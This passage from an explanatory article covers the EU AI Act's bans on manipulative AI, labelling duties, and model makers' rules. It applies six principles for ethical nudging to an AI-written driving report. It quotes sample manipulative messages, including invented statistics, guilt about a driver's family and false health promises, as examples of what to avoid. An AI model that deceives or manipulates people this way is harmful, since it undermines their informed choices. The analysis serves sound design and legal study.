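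3. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It must appreciably reduce the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

The law can cover manipulation that nobody intended. The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training, but not merely incidental lapses by a system whose provider took suitable precautions. Here the law is closer to Klenk's account, in which a designer can be at fault for influence that nobody planned, than to accounts that require intent.

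Because the ban requires harm, most bad feedback remains legal. A driving report that invents a statistic to make someone brake gently is deceptive, but gentler braking rarely hurts anyone. The Commission's nearest example is a well-being chatbot that drives some users to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies, even though the provider meant to encourage healthy habits. A driving app could cause similar harm if it shamed people about hard braking until some of them hesitated to brake when a child stepped into the road.

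Article 5 also bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban applies even if the system doesn't reduce the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats these people as already less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include children, older people and people in extreme poverty, and it says that debt, unemployment or migration status may also count. The ban might cover an app that learned that drivers in debt respond to hints about losing work, and used those hints to keep exhausted drivers on the road. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban, but exploiting it could still fall under the ban on manipulation.

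The Commission distinguishes this from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A lawful persuader is open about the system's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to judge that information. The Commission even accepts a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques, as long as it operates openly and users freely agree to it. Developers therefore have a legal as well as an ethical reason to write an honest sign-up screen.

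The Commission points to European consumer law, under which even correct information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. SaferDrive opens with an improvement even in a bad week, which is the sort of presentation that rule is meant to cover.

A separate ban, which matters for company drivers, prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The safety exception might cover a system that detects an angry driver and suggests a break. A system that uses the driver's anger to choose the sentence most likely to persuade him would be much harder to defend.

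Companies that break any of these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The 2026 amendment and the labelling rules

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which was meant to simplify how the rules take effect (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment added two bans to Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026. They cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people remain.

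The Act also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark that text as artificial in a machine-readable form, which a driver reading a letter on his phone wouldn't see. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date and 2 December 2026 for older ones.

Under two other duties, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and organisations must label certain AI-written publications on matters of public interest. A private weekly letter isn't a publication, and it isn't obviously a conversation, so it is unclear whether a report signed "Your Driving Safety Specialist Agent" would need a visible label. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the driver that the model was instructed to persuade him.

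### The model makers' own rules

The company that makes the model sets limits as well. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build on the model ("operators") restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn it against them. Claude is supposed to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them.

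OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. It forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. This ban gives less guidance about an agenda that the developer supplies, such as getting drivers to brake more gently.

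These rules are mainly meant for people who talk to the model, and a driver who gets a weekly report doesn't. Thompson and colleagues explain that the UK app sends its evidence and the driver's profile to the model as a single message in the user's role. To the model, the app is the user and the driver is only someone the text is about, so writing the driver a persuasive letter looks much like helping a client with correspondence. The protections that model makers promise to users may therefore do little for the driver, and the app's developer has to put the limits in the prompt and check the letters.

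### Six principles for a motivational message

*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical standard. It examines how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot that people take home after a stroke. Two specialists in human–computer interaction analysed the options, and four legal scholars corrected their analysis over three rounds. One of their questions was when encouragement to take medicine or do exercises becomes manipulation. They answered with six principles and a pair of examples for each, paraphrased here.

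| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | An offer to start hand exercises now or later | A warning that recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Transparency | A reminder that explains it comes from the rehabilitation plan | An instruction to exercise, with no explanation |
| Truthfulness | A note that today's questionnaire helps to track recovery | An invented claim that 90% of similar patients never miss a session |
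| Proportionality | A statement that medication supports recovery | A promise that medication rules out another stroke |
| Considering vulnerabilities | A shorter session for a patient who feels tired | A claim that skipping exercises fails the patient's family |
| Alignment with user goals | A prompt about the daily walk the patient chose | A demand for 10,000 steps that the patient never chose |

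Marsfeldt and colleagues present the right-hand column as influence that the AI Act would prohibit. That overstates the law, since the ban also requires significant harm, and telling someone to exercise without explaining why is bossy but not that harmful. A promise that pills rule out another stroke comes much closer to meeting the requirement, because a patient who believes it might ignore new symptoms. The principles are stricter than the Act, which makes them more useful to a designer who wants to do more than comply with the law.

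Agrawal applies the truthfulness principle to shopping notifications, and counts "Only 1 left!" as manipulation when there is plenty of stock. An insurer's app would be manipulative in the same way if it told customers they had one last chance to keep a discount that was never at risk.

Marsfeldt and colleagues also warn about conflicts of interest. They are more comfortable encouraging a treatment that a clinician prescribed than steering patients towards a particular brand, which may break consumer law. A driver has no clinician to set his goal, so it matters more who sets it.

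To see how the principles work on a driving report, suppose a delivery company's app sends this to a driver who has never told it what he wants:

> "You braked hard six times this week, four of them at the Mill Road roundabout. Braking earlier there lowers the risk of someone hitting you from behind. Nine in ten of our drivers manage it, and your family is counting on you to do the same. Start slowing at the petrol station tomorrow."

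Assume that the braking figures and the comparison with other drivers are correct.

| Principle | Does the message meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | Partly | He can ignore it, but it ends with an order. |
| Transparency | No | It gives a reason to brake earlier, but not that the company wants this or that a model wrote the letter to persuade him. |
| Truthfulness | No | The app knows nothing about what his family expects. |
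| Proportionality | Yes | It mentions a lower risk and doesn't promise safety. |
| Considering vulnerabilities | No | The line about his family works on guilt. |
| Alignment with user goals | No | The company chose the goal and nobody asked him. |

The message fully meets one principle. Most of the repairs are small, but the developer first has to ask the driver what he wants. If he had said that he would like a calmer drive to the depot, the message could read:

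> You told us you'd like a calmer drive to the depot. You braked hard six times this week, four of them at the Mill Road roundabout. Starting to slow at the petrol station would lower your risk of being hit from behind, and might add a few seconds. Would you like to try it tomorrow, or leave it for now? A language model wrote this for your employer, which asked it to encourage gentler braking. Your manager can't see this message or your answer.

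This version is still persuasive, and it meets all six principles if its last sentence is true. A developer can easily add that sentence to the prompt, but the company has to give up access to the records before the model sends it.
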